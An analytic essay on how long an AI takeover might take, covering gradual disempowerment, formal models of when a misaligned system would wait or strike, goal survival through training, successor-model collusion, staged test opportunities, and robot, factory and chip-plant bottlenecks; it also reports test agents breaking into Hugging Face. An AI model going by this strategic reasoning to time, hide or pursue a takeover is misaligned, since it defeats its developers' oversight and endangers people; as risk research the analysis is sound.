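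Even a perfect forecast of AI adoption wouldn't show how much control people will lose, because a firm whose receptionist drafts letters with a chatbot counts as a user just as much as a firm in which AI sets prices and hires staff. Suppose that firms using AI let it make 5% of their important decisions, and that all firms are the same size. At 22% adoption, AI makes 22% × 5% = 1.1% of all such decisions. If adoption grew steadily to 100% over thirteen years, AI would make 5% of them and people would still make the other 95%.

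People might also lose control while most firms still don't use AI. For example, adoption could stop at 22% while the largest banks, energy companies and arms manufacturers hand over nearly everything to AI. The 13 years are therefore neither a minimum nor a maximum for a takeover.

A better measure would track how much influence people still have. Duvenaud told Wiblin that his co-author Deger Turan, who runs the forecasting platform Metaculus, was working with others on a "Gradual Disempowerment Index" to do this. Duvenaud said this was very hard because it involves defining what a group of people wants and whether they could have got it.

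### Would people notice and change course?

Kulveit and his co-authors argue that a society may notice a loss of control that takes years and still fail to stop it, because competition like that in Critch's story also works against anyone who resists. Those who resist eventually lose their position to those who give in. The state can protect the economy, or public opinion can protect the state, only while the protector is free of the same pressure.

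Duvenaud expects politicians to promise human oversight and voters to support them, election after election, without much effect. Any party that won power would face the same competition from abroad. Mowshowitz adds that stopping the use of AI is harder than stopping its development, because it involves almost every company and government, not just a few developers. Kulveit and his co-authors propose measures including a progressive tax on AI revenue and mandatory human oversight of key decisions, but they say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing a gradual loss of control.

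People also have less time to respond than the whole process takes. Suppose the share of important decisions beyond people's control starts at 1% and doubles every two years. It reaches 16% after eight years and 50% after about 11.3. If people become alarmed at 16%, they have about 3.3 years left before it reaches 50%. A reversal that needed five years of legislation and retraining would come too late.

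This calculation assumes that nothing slows the doubling, and Jedlička's main criticism is of assumptions like this. He argues that Kulveit and Kasirzadeh describe feedback that worsens the loss of control but leave out feedback that would restrain it, such as people interpreting what is happening to them, organising and fighting back. If resistance in the example stretched the doubling time to four years once the share reached 16%, people would have 6.6 years before it reached 50%, and the five-year reversal would succeed.

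Jedlička's historical examples include the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing Riots of the 1830s, in which farm workers destroyed threshing machines. He also cites the American screenwriters who demanded protection from AI in 2023. He argues that the workers whom AI threatens are often highly skilled and may be better at organising than earlier generations. But he concedes that the direct effects of the early revolts were often short-lived and that current protests are too small to stop AI. His examples are good evidence that people would openly resist a gradual loss of control, but weaker evidence that they would succeed.

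Protests could cause people to lose political control sooner. Duvenaud imagines a country where 30% or 40% of people have no job and plenty of time to protest. A government that no longer needed their work might respond by restricting their freedom.

Jedlička also objects to the idea that every country would follow the same path. The European Union regulates AI more strictly than the United States does, and China controls it in other ways. If people lost control in one region after 10 years and in another after 25, losing control worldwide would take 25 years, unless the first region could impose its will on the second. How much time these regional differences add depends on whether a cautious country can stay independent, which Kulveit and his co-authors doubt.

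The economist Tyler Cowen, whom Mowshowitz quotes, asks when people were ever in control. He also expects rival AI systems to keep one another in check, since American and Chinese systems, for example, are unlikely to conspire. Mowshowitz replies that competition between AI systems pushes people aside in this scenario, without any conspiracy. He grants that nobody has ever steered the world as a whole, but says institutions that failed people badly enough eventually had to change, because they could not function without those people. On this view, people lose control when institutions that fail them no longer have to change, which gives an estimator something more definite to look for.

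Some critics accept that people might lose influence but doubt that this alone would be catastrophic. Citing the AI safety researchers Ryan Greenblatt and Fabien Roger, one commenter on the LessWrong copy of Mowshowitz's essay considers gradual disempowerment a problem but "not really an existential threat by itself".

Gradual disempowerment may also be interrupted before it is complete. Duvenaud told Wiblin that he considers this the most likely future, with a faster takeover or a failure of alignment overtaking the gradual process partway through. If the gradual process needed 20 years and each year carried a 10% chance of a faster takeover, the chance of getting through all 20 years without one would be 0.9^20, or about 12%. Long estimates therefore apply only if no system with a motive to take over sooner gets the opportunity.

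## How long a misaligned system would wait before acting

A system with a motive and an opportunity to take over might still wait, because its chances of success could improve. It could become more capable, gain access to more computers and machines, or win more trust. But it could also lose the opportunity while it waits. Its developers might retrain it and change its goals, replace it with a newer model, or cancel the project for commercial reasons. People might discover what it wants, or a rival system might act first.

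The size of these risks helps determine when the first serious attempt comes and how capable the system behind it is. If waiting is fairly safe, a very capable system makes the attempt late, after years in which nothing seems wrong. The attempt comes earlier if waiting is dangerous, and the system making it may be superhuman at some tasks and still make elementary mistakes at others. Precautions that a superintelligence would see through might work against such a system.

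### A model in which waiting never pays

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) reduces the decision whether to seize control to four numbers. The system earns a reward r from its ordinary work in each time step that it runs. While people control it, they shut it down with probability p in each step, after which it earns nothing. It can seize control at a one-off cost C, after which nobody can ever shut it down. The system values a reward one step away at γ (gamma) times the same reward now, where γ is between 0 and 1 and a higher γ means a more patient system.

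A system that always cooperates can expect a total of:

value of cooperating = r / (1 − γ(1 − p))

A system that seizes control at once gives up that step's reward, pays the cost, and earns r in every later step:

value of taking over = γr / (1 − γ) − C

If r is 1, taking over is the better choice whenever C is below:

C* = γ / (1 − γ) − 1 / (1 − γ(1 − p))

| System | γ | p | Value of cooperating | Value of taking over, before the cost | Highest cost it would pay |
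|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | 0.99 | 1% | 50.25 | 99 | 48.75 |
| Fairly patient | 0.9 | 10% | 5.26 | 9 | 3.74 |
| Impatient | 0.5 | 50% | 1.33 | 1 | None |

The patient system would give up nearly 49 steps' worth of reward to remove a 1% risk of shutdown. The impatient system gives later steps so little weight that losing one step's reward now outweighs them all. It would cooperate even if it lost nothing else by taking over and there were a 50% chance that people would shut it down at each step.

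The steps have no fixed length, so we can't infer much about calendar time from "patient" here. At a γ of 0.99, a reward loses half its value after about 69 steps, which is about ten weeks if a step is a day and nearly six years if a step is a month.

In this model, a system acts either immediately or never, because every attempt succeeds and has the same cost however long the system waits. If takeover costs the patient system 1, acting now is worth 98. Waiting one step first is worth 1 + 0.99 × 0.99 × 98, or about 97, because the extra reward doesn't make up for the delay and the risk of shutdown. Saklakov acknowledges in a footnote that the analysis would be more complex if waiting raised the chance of success or lowered the cost. In most takeover scenarios, waiting has at least one of these effects.

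The model also assumes that a system earns no more reward per step after a takeover than before. The takeover only protects it from shutdown, so without that risk it would have no reason to act. Systems in takeover stories usually want control because it would let them do far more. If the reward per step doubled after a takeover, the impatient system's total would be 2 instead of 1, and it would give up as much as 0.67 to take over. Impatience is therefore weaker protection than the table suggests when a takeover would bring large gains.

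Saklakov then considers how people would respond. If both sides know that the system would gain or break even by taking over, people do best to shut it down first, and the system has no reason to go on cooperating. Peace is stable only if the system would lose by attacking. A misaligned system can therefore wait safely only while people are unsure of its motive. Saklakov also argues that checking an advanced system's incentives could take an impractical amount of computation, so people may well be unsure.

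### When waiting improves the odds

A small change allows for attempts that can fail. The illustration below is not Saklakov's, and its numbers are invented. Suppose that an attempt after t months succeeds with probability 1 − e^(−gt), which starts at zero and rises towards certainty. The number g sets how fast it rises. Suppose also that the system runs a steady monthly risk h of losing its opportunity, for whatever reason. The chance that it keeps the opportunity for t months and then succeeds is:

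overall chance = e^(−ht) × (1 − e^(−gt))

This is highest when the system waits for:

t = ln(1 + g/h) / g

An attempt at that moment would succeed with probability g / (g + h). The table uses g = 0.1, which gives an attempt a 70% chance of success after a year.

| Monthly risk h | Best wait | Chance of still having the opportunity | Chance that the attempt then succeeds | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
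| 0.01 | 24 months | 79% | 91% | 72% |
| 0.05 | 11 months | 58% | 67% | 38% |
| 0.2 | 4 months | 44% | 33% | 15% |

At the highest risk, the system's best choice is to act when it has only a one-in-three chance of success. Two out of three such attempts would fail even though the system had calculated correctly, so a failed attempt would be poor evidence that the system was stupid or that a slightly better one would also fail.

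Independent risks add up. If a system faces monthly risks of 0.01 from cancellation, 0.02 from discovery and 0.02 from rivals, its total monthly risk, h, is 0.05. Impatience has the same effect as risk, so a system that discounts the future by 1% a month should act as if h were about 0.01 higher.

Some risks, such as a developer's bankruptcy or a war, may be beyond the system's control, and they limit how long it can reasonably wait for a near-certain victory. Cutting the risk from 0.01 to 0.001 would extend the best wait from 24 months to 46, but the extra 22 months would raise the chance of success only from 91% to 99%.

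If AI progress sped up, the system's chances might improve faster, but it would probably also be retrained or replaced sooner. Doubling both g and h halves the best waiting time and leaves the odds unchanged.

The formula holds both rates constant, though both are likely to change. The chance of success could fall if defences improved faster than the system did, or rise sharply if someone put the system in charge of a factory. The risk could shrink as people came to trust the system, which is why Agent-5 in *AI 2027* declines to attempt a coup. If the retraining date were known, the system would face a deadline instead of a steady risk.

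A real system would also have to guess both numbers. If it believed the risk was 0.05 when it was really 0.2, it would wait 11 months instead of 4, and its overall chance would drop from 15% to 7%.

The formula also includes no reward for cooperating and no penalty for failing, so under it the system always attempts a takeover eventually. If peaceful cooperation instead gave the system a fifth of what it could get from a takeover, then at a risk of 0.2 its 15% chance of success would not be worth taking, and the system would never act. At a risk of 0.01, it would still wait two years and then attack.

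### Would the system's goals survive training?

Retraining may be the largest of these risks. If training replaced one strange goal with another, people might not notice or care, but the system would lose the goal it had been waiting to pursue.

Carlsmith examines the usual argument that a misaligned system's goals would survive training, which is that a system that understands its situation performs well in order to avoid being changed. In the strongest version, which he calls the crystallization hypothesis, the goals then stop changing. The system already aims for high reward, if only as a means to something else, so training can improve only its skills. If this is right, a system could go through any number of training rounds with almost no risk to its goals.

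Carlsmith doubts that training can improve a system's skills without changing its values, and explains why with a thought experiment. A trillionaire offers an altruist billions of dollars to give away in return for a million years of stacking bricks in the desert. Meanwhile, a machine adjusts the altruist's brain to reinforce whatever led to better stacking. If values and skills were separate, the altruist would become extremely good at stacking bricks but otherwise stay the same. Carlsmith thinks it more likely that the altruist would learn to love good brickwork and feel disgust at bad brickwork. Much of what makes someone good at a task, such as what they notice and what bothers them, is also part of what they care about.

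Another objection, which Carlsmith credits to Katja Grace, is that a system might see no point in performing well for the sake of its goal if it expected training to let that goal change. Almost any long-term goal would give a system the same reason to perform well, so the goal's content doesn't affect performance and nothing in training holds it in place. A system that wanted paperclips could drift into wanting staples without any visible change in its behaviour.

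However, the goal may not have to survive intact. In another of Carlsmith's examples, training turns a system that wants paperclips into one that wants *blue* paperclips. The later system would waste some resources on paint, but the earlier one would still much prefer it to a system that wanted something else. Such partial changes have the same effect on the best wait as the monthly risk. If each month's training made the future 5% less valuable by the system's present standards, that would add about 0.05 to h. With a g of 0.1 and other risks of 0.01, the best wait would fall from 24 months to about 10.

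Small changes might also prevent an attempt altogether. Each version of the system could consider the next change too small to resist, until the final version wanted something the original would have done anything to prevent. Or the system might have no firm goal to protect. People mostly accept that books and friendships will change what they care about, and training would give a system with a similar attitude no reason to act early.

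Even a system that wants to avoid retraining may do best to wait. If an escape attempt is bound to fail, the system's developers will probably respond by changing it more than they would have otherwise. Carlsmith makes this point about someone trapped in the brick-stacking desert, who might preserve more of their values by stacking well than by attempting a hopeless escape. The threat of retraining therefore gives a system reason to act sooner only if the attempt has a real chance of success.

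All of this is theoretical, and Carlsmith suggested in 2023 that we might learn more from experiments. He didn't consider patient deception the most likely result of training, partly because he was unsure whether goals would survive. He estimated about a 25% chance that a goal-directed model somewhat better than people, trained by standard methods, would perform well in substantial part to gain power later.

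### Plans that outlast the model

Even if a system's goals survived training, the system might soon be out of date. The research organisation Epoch AI combines scores from more than 50 benchmarks into an index of AI capability and tracks which model leads it. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Between February 2024 and June 2026, seventeen models held the lead for a median of about seven weeks, and none held it for 100 days. At that pace, the lead would change about 15 times during a 24-month wait.

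A misaligned model may still have an opportunity to act after it loses the lead. It can stay in service for a long time, and Epoch AI points out that some leads ended because of differences too small to be statistically significant. But it may face stronger rivals, and its developers can use newer models to monitor it.

Assuming that losing the lead always ends the opportunity gives a lower limit for the wait. If the risk were constant, a median lead of seven weeks would correspond to an h of about 0.43. With a g of 0.1, the best wait would then be about two months, and the attempt would have a 19% chance of success. The true risk from replacement is probably much lower, but few individual models could count on a strong position for years.

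A plan that takes years needs successors that share the goal. Carlsmith illustrates the difficulty with three yearly generations of a company's models, here called A, B and C. Model A wants to create a certain data structure, but only Model C will be able to escape the developer's control. Good behaviour might protect Model A's goal during its own training, but it would not give Model C the same goal.

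If the company used Model A to help train Model B, Model A could try to pass on its goal. It would need the skill to do this and an opportunity while people were monitoring its work, and Model B would then need both to pass the goal to Model C. If each handover had an independent 80% chance of success, the goal would survive two handovers 64% of the time and ten handovers 11% of the time.

No handover is necessary if the models have similar goals. Companies tend to build successive models in similar ways from similar data, and Carlsmith expects their values to resemble one another much more than they resemble any person's. Model A might then help Model C without any agreement between them. He considers this one of the most worrying possibilities, but says differences in training could also push models' goals far apart. If the goals do match, replacing a model removes little of the danger,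 because the preparation could continue for years even if each model was in service for only a few months.

Models with different goals might still cooperate if the earlier one expected a reward. Model A could help Model C escape in return for a share of the power Model C gained. But Model C might not exist yet when Model A had to decide, and Model C could refuse to share that power once it was free. Some theorists think very advanced systems could predict each other well enough for such bargains to hold. Carlsmith doubts this would work for models only somewhat more capable than people.

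Competition from other AI systems also makes waiting less attractive. Carlsmith imagines a model at a second-tier company that foresees a general AI uprising within a few years. It could survive until then and join in, but so many systems with different goals would be competing for power that it might end up with nothing.

How far ahead a model plans depends on whether its goal refers to the model itself. A model that wants a certain thing to exist can care about what happens after it stops running, and any successor with the same aim could carry on the work. If it wants *itself* to achieve something, its plans may have to end when the company retires it. Carlsmith's model that cares about gold coins for only six months is too impatient for a takeover a year away. A model that cares about the next ten years, but only about its own actions, could be in the same position if its developer replaced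 it after six months.

### Acting too early

Calculations like these assume that a system judges its own chances well. Some people who study AI risk expect the first takeover attempts to come from systems that misjudge theirs. The systems that try will be those that think they can win, and among many systems with no real chance, some may badly overestimate themselves.

The more systems there are, the more likely it is that at least one will attempt a takeover. Suppose that no existing system could succeed, but that each has an independent 2% chance of believing it could. With five systems, the chance of at least one attempt is about 10%, and with a hundred it is 87%. This assumes that the systems make different mistakes. A hundred thousand copies of one model would probably share its errors, so for this purpose they might count as a single system.

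However, training tends to reduce overconfidence. A system that trades shares and overrates its own forecasts will lose money, and its developers will correct it. By the time any system has even a 5% chance of taking over, it may judge most things well. But good judgement about markets might not carry over to questions that training never tests, such as how much to care about a future version of itself with different goals. Mistakes on such questions could make one system act too soon and another wait too long.

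Training might encourage a system to wait too long. A system that believes its goals will survive training has a reason to perform well, whether or not the belief is true. Carlsmith notes that because training favours good performance, it could instil this belief in a system whose goals will not survive. Such a system would wait for an opportunity and lose its goals before one came. He points out that this departs from the usual assumption that advanced AI will have an accurate picture of the world.

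Developers can also make opportunities hard to judge by staging false ones. If half of all apparent opportunities were tests, an attempt with a 67% chance of success in a real opportunity would have only about a 33% chance overall. A system that acted hastily would probably reveal itself in a test, while one that waited for clearer evidence might miss real opportunities.

A clumsy takeover attempt by one AI system could harm more capable systems that were still waiting, because frightened people would monitor all AI more closely. A waiting system would therefore have to account for the risk that another system acts recklessly, and if it expected a weaker system's failed attempt to lead to a general shutdown, it would have a reason to act first.

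### Bargaining and open persuasion

Besides hiding or attacking, a misaligned system could earn money and spend it on what it wants, offer useful work in return for concessions, or argue openly for its aims. For example, a system that wanted the world to contain more of some unusual pattern could probably make the pattern a little more fashionable if it talked to millions of people a day. A secret bid for total control would probably fail. Some people therefore expect open methods to suit most systems that are more capable than an ordinary person but not capable enough to take over. If they are right, people would see systems openly pursuing many strange goals before any system seriously attempted a takeover.

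How attractive these methods are depends on how much the system wants. Carlsmith notes that many people would benefit from having a billion dollars or being president, yet few try, because trying demands a lot and usually fails. He compares two systems that could each make a dozen paperclips now or wait for a small chance to take over. One wants as many paperclips as possible and thinks a takeover would let it make 10^70 of them, so it would wait for even a tiny chance. The other wants only for at least one paperclip to exist. It has little reason to wait, because it can make one now and controlling the world would make that outcome only slightly more certain.

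The waiting-time example gives a rough idea of what a deal would have to offer. At a monthly risk of 0.05, the system has a 38% chance of ending up with everything. If it valued resources in proportion to their quantity, it would prefer any guaranteed share above 38% to taking that chance. At a risk of 0.2, it would accept anything above 15%. If its satisfaction instead grew with the square root of its share, so that each extra unit mattered less than the one before, these thresholds would fall to about 15% and 2%. The systems under the most pressure to act early would therefore accept the smallest shares.

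But a system that offers to bargain reveals that it has a motive to take over. In Saklakov's model, people who know that a system would gain from a takeover do best to shut it down, so the system would need good reason to trust them before making an offer. Open persuasion has a similar problem, because developers usually retrain or replace a model that promotes values they dislike. This removes the systems that are open about such values and leaves the ones that share people's goals or hide their own. Bargaining could replace waiting only if people made promises that a system could rely on, and many researchers doubt that people would offer much.

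A system could also trade peacefully now and take over later. Money and an audience gained legally would help it pursue its aims now and would also be useful in a takeover. Trade remains the better choice only as long as taking things by force would do the system more harm than good, and that could change as it became more powerful. Suppose a system traded peacefully for ten years but began to prefer force at the end of the eighth. Its waiting time would be the last two years, though observers might not be able to distinguish them from the first eight.

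## Which stages set the minimum time

Once a system acts, its takeover lasts at least as long as the critical path of its plan. Four kinds of work recur on that path: computer work, research that needs experiments, building robots and factories, and replacing human labour in power stations and chip plants. Computer work can take hours, while replacing human labour may take decades. The evidence gets weaker in the order listed, because AI systems have already done some of the computer work, but nobody has seen an industry run without people.

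### Software

Very little of the time that computer work takes is irreducible. Programs need time to run, and a system sometimes has to wait for a person to answer a message or approve a request, but most of the rest is thinking, which can be sped up.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models on a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network that would take a person about 20 hours. In April 2026, a model became the first to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. If the steps were independent and equally hard, that would mean a success rate of about 96% per step. With only 10 attempts, though, the result is consistent with a true success rate for the whole attack anywhere between 7% and 65%.

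The 20 hours are a person's working time. If the task consisted entirely of thinking, a system running at 50 times human speed would finish it in 24 minutes.

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing their computer-security skills, supposedly in isolation. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and METR reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined in. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, so working out who was responsible took longer than the attack.

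At most, these two cases show how long it might take to gain access to computers, which is an early stage in most scenarios. AISI's network was a simulation, and a model that failed could start again. According to METR, the agents in July seem mainly to have been trying to find out how their test was scored, and people could still contain them afterwards. If gaining access took three days and the rest of a takeover took ten months, making access instantaneous would shorten the total by about 1%.

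AI research is slower than other software work because it requires experiments as well as coding. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, these experiments run entirely on computers, but researchers often wait days for one to finish.

### Experiments and new technology

A post by Cotra on the blog Planned Obsolescence describes three views of how quickly AI could invent new physical technology if it could do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers. People who expect a fast takeoff think AI would first spend some months improving itself, while physical technology hardly changed. It would then need only months, weeks or days to create things that would have taken people centuries. Others expect this to take years, because they think AI could not improve so fast until machines also did the physical work of making chips and supplying power. Many people who aren't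 worried about AI seem to expect research to speed up only modestly, if at all.

Sceptics of the fast view argue that, besides ideas, engineers need precise equipment, suitable materials and data from repeated tests, and that they learn much of what they know by doing the work. The F-35 fighter took about 15 years to get from first design to large-scale production. Extra researchers don't seem to have made progress much faster, even though scientists publish more than a hundred times as many papers a year as they did about seventy years ago.

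The F-35 shows how long such a project takes people, but not how much of the 15 years would remain if the thinking were instantaneous. The growth in papers is a more general objection, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* has an answer to it. Its authors, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, use this model:

pace of progress ∝ (research effort)^0.75 / (level of technology)^2.4

The exponent 0.75 means that doubling the effort makes progress only about 1.7 times as fast, because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent 2.4 means that ideas get harder to find, so a 10% improvement in technology slows further progress by about 20%. Keeping progress steady therefore requires more and more researchers.

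Research effort would have to grow about 600-fold in a decade to produce a century of progress in that time. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect growth to exceed this easily once AI matches human researchers. In their conservative scenario, effort grows fivefold each year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade, which would bring more than 300 years of progress.

That calculation counts only thinking. To include equipment and physical labour, they split research effort in two:

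research effort = thinking^0.7 × physical resources^0.3

If physical resources stayed the same, a tenfold speed-up would take about 3.7 times as much thinking as before. This hardly matters if thinking grows ten-million-fold. But the equation assumes that more thinking can always make up for a lack of laboratories. With a million times as much thinking and no new equipment, progress would at first be about 1,400 times as fast. Under Amdahl's law, a project that spends 30% of its time on outside delay can never go more than 3.3 times as fast. (The 0.3 in the equation comes from shares of research spending, not time, so the comparison shows only how much the choice of model matters.)

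A footnote in the paper gives a stricter model, which Trammell suggested. It assumes that AI would first do the research that can run in parallel, leaving mostly experiments that have to follow one another. On the paper's figures, progress ten times as fast would then take about 160,000 times as much research effort, compared with 22 times in the original model. A ten-million-fold increase would still be enough, but only if ideas did not get harder to find. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that their case is less clear under this model, but they still think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not.

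Simulation can replace much of the laboratory work in some fields. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein shapes, produced as much in one year as experiments would have produced in 80 years. But it mainly predicts a protein's final shape, and experiments reveal other details that drug developers need. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the fastest progress in fields such as mathematics and computational biology, and slower progress where experiments are slow or expensive, as in particle physics and drug development.

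They also argue that slow fields need not hold back the average rate of progress. The average is less relevant to a takeover, because a plan usually depends on a particular technology. If that technology requires slow experiments, a century's worth of progress in mathematics may not make it arrive any sooner.

The average allows a rough check on Clymer's story, in which a system takes four months to develop something thought to be at least ten years away. At a century of progress per decade, ten years of progress would take one year. Making that progress in four months requires 30 times the human pace, which is about the average pace in the calculation that leaves out experiments.

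For a particular technology, it is more useful to ask how many rounds of experiments the work needs, when each round depends on the results of the one before:

time for experiments = number of rounds × time per round

A system can run thousands of tests in parallel within a round, but this does not shorten the round. The numbers below are invented.

| | Each round takes 5 days | Each round takes 3 months |
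|---|---|---|
| 5 rounds | 25 days | 15 months |
| 30 rounds | 5 months | 7.5 years |

Better thinking mainly reduces the number of rounds of testing, because a system that learns more from each result needs fewer rounds. The length of each round depends more on what is being tested and on the equipment. Estimates of weeks and years can therefore both be right, for different technologies, but an estimate of weeks is hard to defend if every round requires a new machine.

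Regulators can add further delay. The US Food and Drug Administration held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine almost a month after the final trial results came out. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that this may be partly because the agency has to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. An AI that ignored regulators would avoid these delays, but it would be more likely to attract attention.

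### Robots and factories

A technology that works in the laboratory still has to go into production. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that output was doubling every six months. They don't consider the doubling a reliable trend, because the numbers are small and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing.

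They then suppose that robots suddenly become very useful at the end of 2027 and that money is no obstacle. They think factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. More than 15 million would require things to go unusually well.

Building factories would take much of the first year. With unlimited money, a new factory would take six to nine months in China, but two years or more in most Western countries. Converting an existing American car plant could take six to ten months. Robot makers would also run short of precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. Even if all current world production went into humanoids, it would be enough for only about 500,000 a year.

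Denain and Rivière assume that people manage the expansion and mostly leave out robots that build other robots. A superintelligent manager might well beat their figures, but it would start with the same factories and the same shortage of gears.

Construction times can differ between sources even for the same building. Tesla's factory in Shanghai is a popular example of fast construction. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* says it took ten months, while Denain and Rivière count eight months from groundbreaking to trial production. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a calculation of how fast a fully automated economy could grow, gives 168 days. The three figures may well use different end points, and using the shortest instead of the longest would nearly halve the estimated length of the stage.

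#### How fast could industry double?

Once robots can build factories and more robots, growth compounds. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) estimates the pace from US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He assumes that machines can do all human work but that production methods otherwise stay as they were in 2017. If the economy reinvested everything it made, physical output could double about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays.

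*The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that output would double in about ten and a half months if factories were staffed around the clock, as in wartime, and buildings and equipment were ready as soon as someone ordered them. If each building instead tied up money and materials for two years on average, doubling would take about 17 months. That is less than two years because about half of the investment goes into things other than buildings, and these are still assumed to arrive at once.

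Even instant construction would leave a doubling time of almost a year, because existing machines would still need that long to produce another set of machines and the materials and power for them. Thinking faster doesn't make a steelworks produce more steel per hour, although better thinking could improve the steelworks, a possibility this calculation deliberately excludes.

Growing from one million robots to one billion takes about ten doublings. That is about ten years if the number doubles every year, or two and a half years if it doubles every quarter. The table applies the same arithmetic to published figures.

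| Basis for the estimate | Doubling time | Ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Factories take two years to copy themselves, and three-quarters of them do so (*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*) | 2.5 years | 25 years |
| Factories staffed around the clock, with delays and costlier mining and energy (*The AI Industrial Explosion*) | 1.2 years | 12 years |
| The same, but with machines running every hour of the week (*The AI Industrial Explosion*) | 9 months | 7.5 years |
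| Each robot costs $100,000 and earns the price of another (*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*) | About 6 months | 5 years |
| Fruit flies in ideal conditions (*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*) | Under a week | Under ten weeks |

The six-month figure shows only that robots could pay for their own expansion. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks, but no factory gets built that fast. Fruit flies show that something complicated can copy itself in days, but they are weak evidence about an industry that has to mine ore and smelt metal. MacAskill and Moorhouse don't claim to know how fast industry could eventually grow.

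The ten doublings also exclude the time needed to make the first million robots. In Denain and Rivière's example, making them would take very roughly three years from the moment demand jumps. Adding the ten doublings gives about 5.5 years at one doubling a quarter, or 13 years at one a year.

Other parts of the economy might grow more slowly than robot production. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double the first time and two years the second. A billion robots using one kilowatt each would need the full output of a thousand one-gigawatt power stations, not counting power for the chips that control them. If building those stations took longer than building the robots, it would set the minimum time.

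A takeover might need far fewer than a billion robots. Growing from one million to thirty million would take about five doublings instead of ten, which halves the time after the first million. But halving the target saves only one doubling, so an estimator doesn't need the exact number of robots, and the doubling time matters more.

The Second World War shows how fast people have managed such a build-up. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* recounts that the US government asked Ford to build a bomber factory at Willow Run, and three years later it was producing a bomber every hour. The project had almost unlimited money and Ford's experience of building and staffing factories. Synthetic rubber took four years to grow from almost nothing into a full industry, according to Denain and Rivière.

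*AI 2027* assumes that superintelligence could transform industry in about one year instead of three. If superintelligence changed only the speed of thought, this estimate would require outside delays to account for at most one of Willow Run's three years. *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, written by someone who worked on the scenario, expresses scepticism about the one-year figure, but bases it only on vague rules of thumb.

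### Could AI keep running without people?

To be self-sufficient, AI systems would have to maintain and replace everything they run on, including robots, power stations and chips, without human labour. Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, considers this plausible within 5 to 10 years.

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a discussion between Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee, Cotra thought it more likely than not that AI would stop needing humans within 10 years. Lee gave that less than a 10% chance within 20 years and a median of 50 years, with a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens. These are forecasts of a date, but Lee also estimated the length of the stage itself. He thought it would take 10 to 20 years to go from a working prototype with human abilities to 100 million or a billion cheap, easily repaired robots.

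Cotra and Lee disagree partly about what today's robots lack. Cotra thinks the main problem is their intelligence, in which case better AI could quickly make existing designs useful. Lee thinks their bodies are also inadequate, especially their hands. He says even a very clever robot would not be economical if it had to go back to the factory after a week because an elbow motor had worn out.

Lee is cautious because of his experience reporting on robots. Six years earlier, he saw small delivery robots working well at a university, and they seemed about to appear everywhere. The company behind them has grown a lot since, but the robots are still not everywhere. This is good evidence about how fast businesses adopt robots, but weaker evidence about a takeover, because thin profits might not deter an AI system that needed robots to survive.

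#### Restarting the chip plants

Chip plants may be the hardest part to replace. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production, because the textbooks leave out much of the necessary knowledge held by thousands of workers, such as which settings a particular machine needs to avoid a particular fault.

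Cotra replies that AI systems would probably have learned this work already, since companies would profit from training them to do it. She adds that untrained systems might still learn from textbooks and trial and error, though they would do the work badly at first. Her first reply depends on when the workers disappear. Losing them would hardly matter if AI had already run the plants for years, but Lee's estimate of decades becomes more relevant if they disappear before the handover.

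Tasks that machines can't do would limit production much more if no people were left. Binder calculates that if people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because people freed from the other tasks could do that one. Lee points out that those tasks would be scattered around the world. A mine in Chile might need someone there to do the last 1% of the work. With nobody left, even one task that machines couldn't do could stop production of everything that depended on it. An economy could therefore grow very fast for years while people did the remaining tasks, and still collapse without them.

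In another post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra explains that no major industry so far could produce anything without people. Tractors and harvesters have greatly increased what farms produce, but output would still fall to zero if all the people left. She calls the first point at which machines could produce anything alone "adequacy", even if they did so extremely slowly and wastefully. "Supremacy" comes later, when an industry would produce more if people stopped taking part. Just to survive without people, AI needs adequacy in chips, power and everything that supplies them.

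#### After a collapse

The most extreme version of the question is whether an AI system could survive after destroying the human economy without yet having a replacement. People who think so offer a thought experiment in which everyone on Earth suddenly dies, leaving a single AI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann. It runs on one chip connected to a solar panel and controls two robots. The robots build more robots from scavenged parts and collect more chips and panels, with each additional set running another copy of the AI.

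Solar cells can work for 30 years, and chips reportedly last for decades if they stay clean and cool. Robots could also collect many more chips from data centres. On this view, the AI would need a long time to make new chips, but the existing hardware would last long enough. The AI could also use a simpler method than modern chip plants do, filling huge warehouses with machines that are easy to build but too slow to make commercial sense.

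Sceptics expect the system to fail long before then, with electricity grids collapsing within days and robots and chips no longer working within weeks or months because they depend on modern supply chains. By one estimate, AI systems in this position would need at least 300 to 3,000 years before they could keep producing robots, because they would have little computing power and the most accessible resources would be gone.

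Much of this disagreement disappears once both sides assume the same power supply. A system that depends on the grid may have only days, while one with its own solar panels may have decades. The sceptic who estimated centuries accepted that a system with independent solar power could rebuild supply chains, though slowly and with difficulty.

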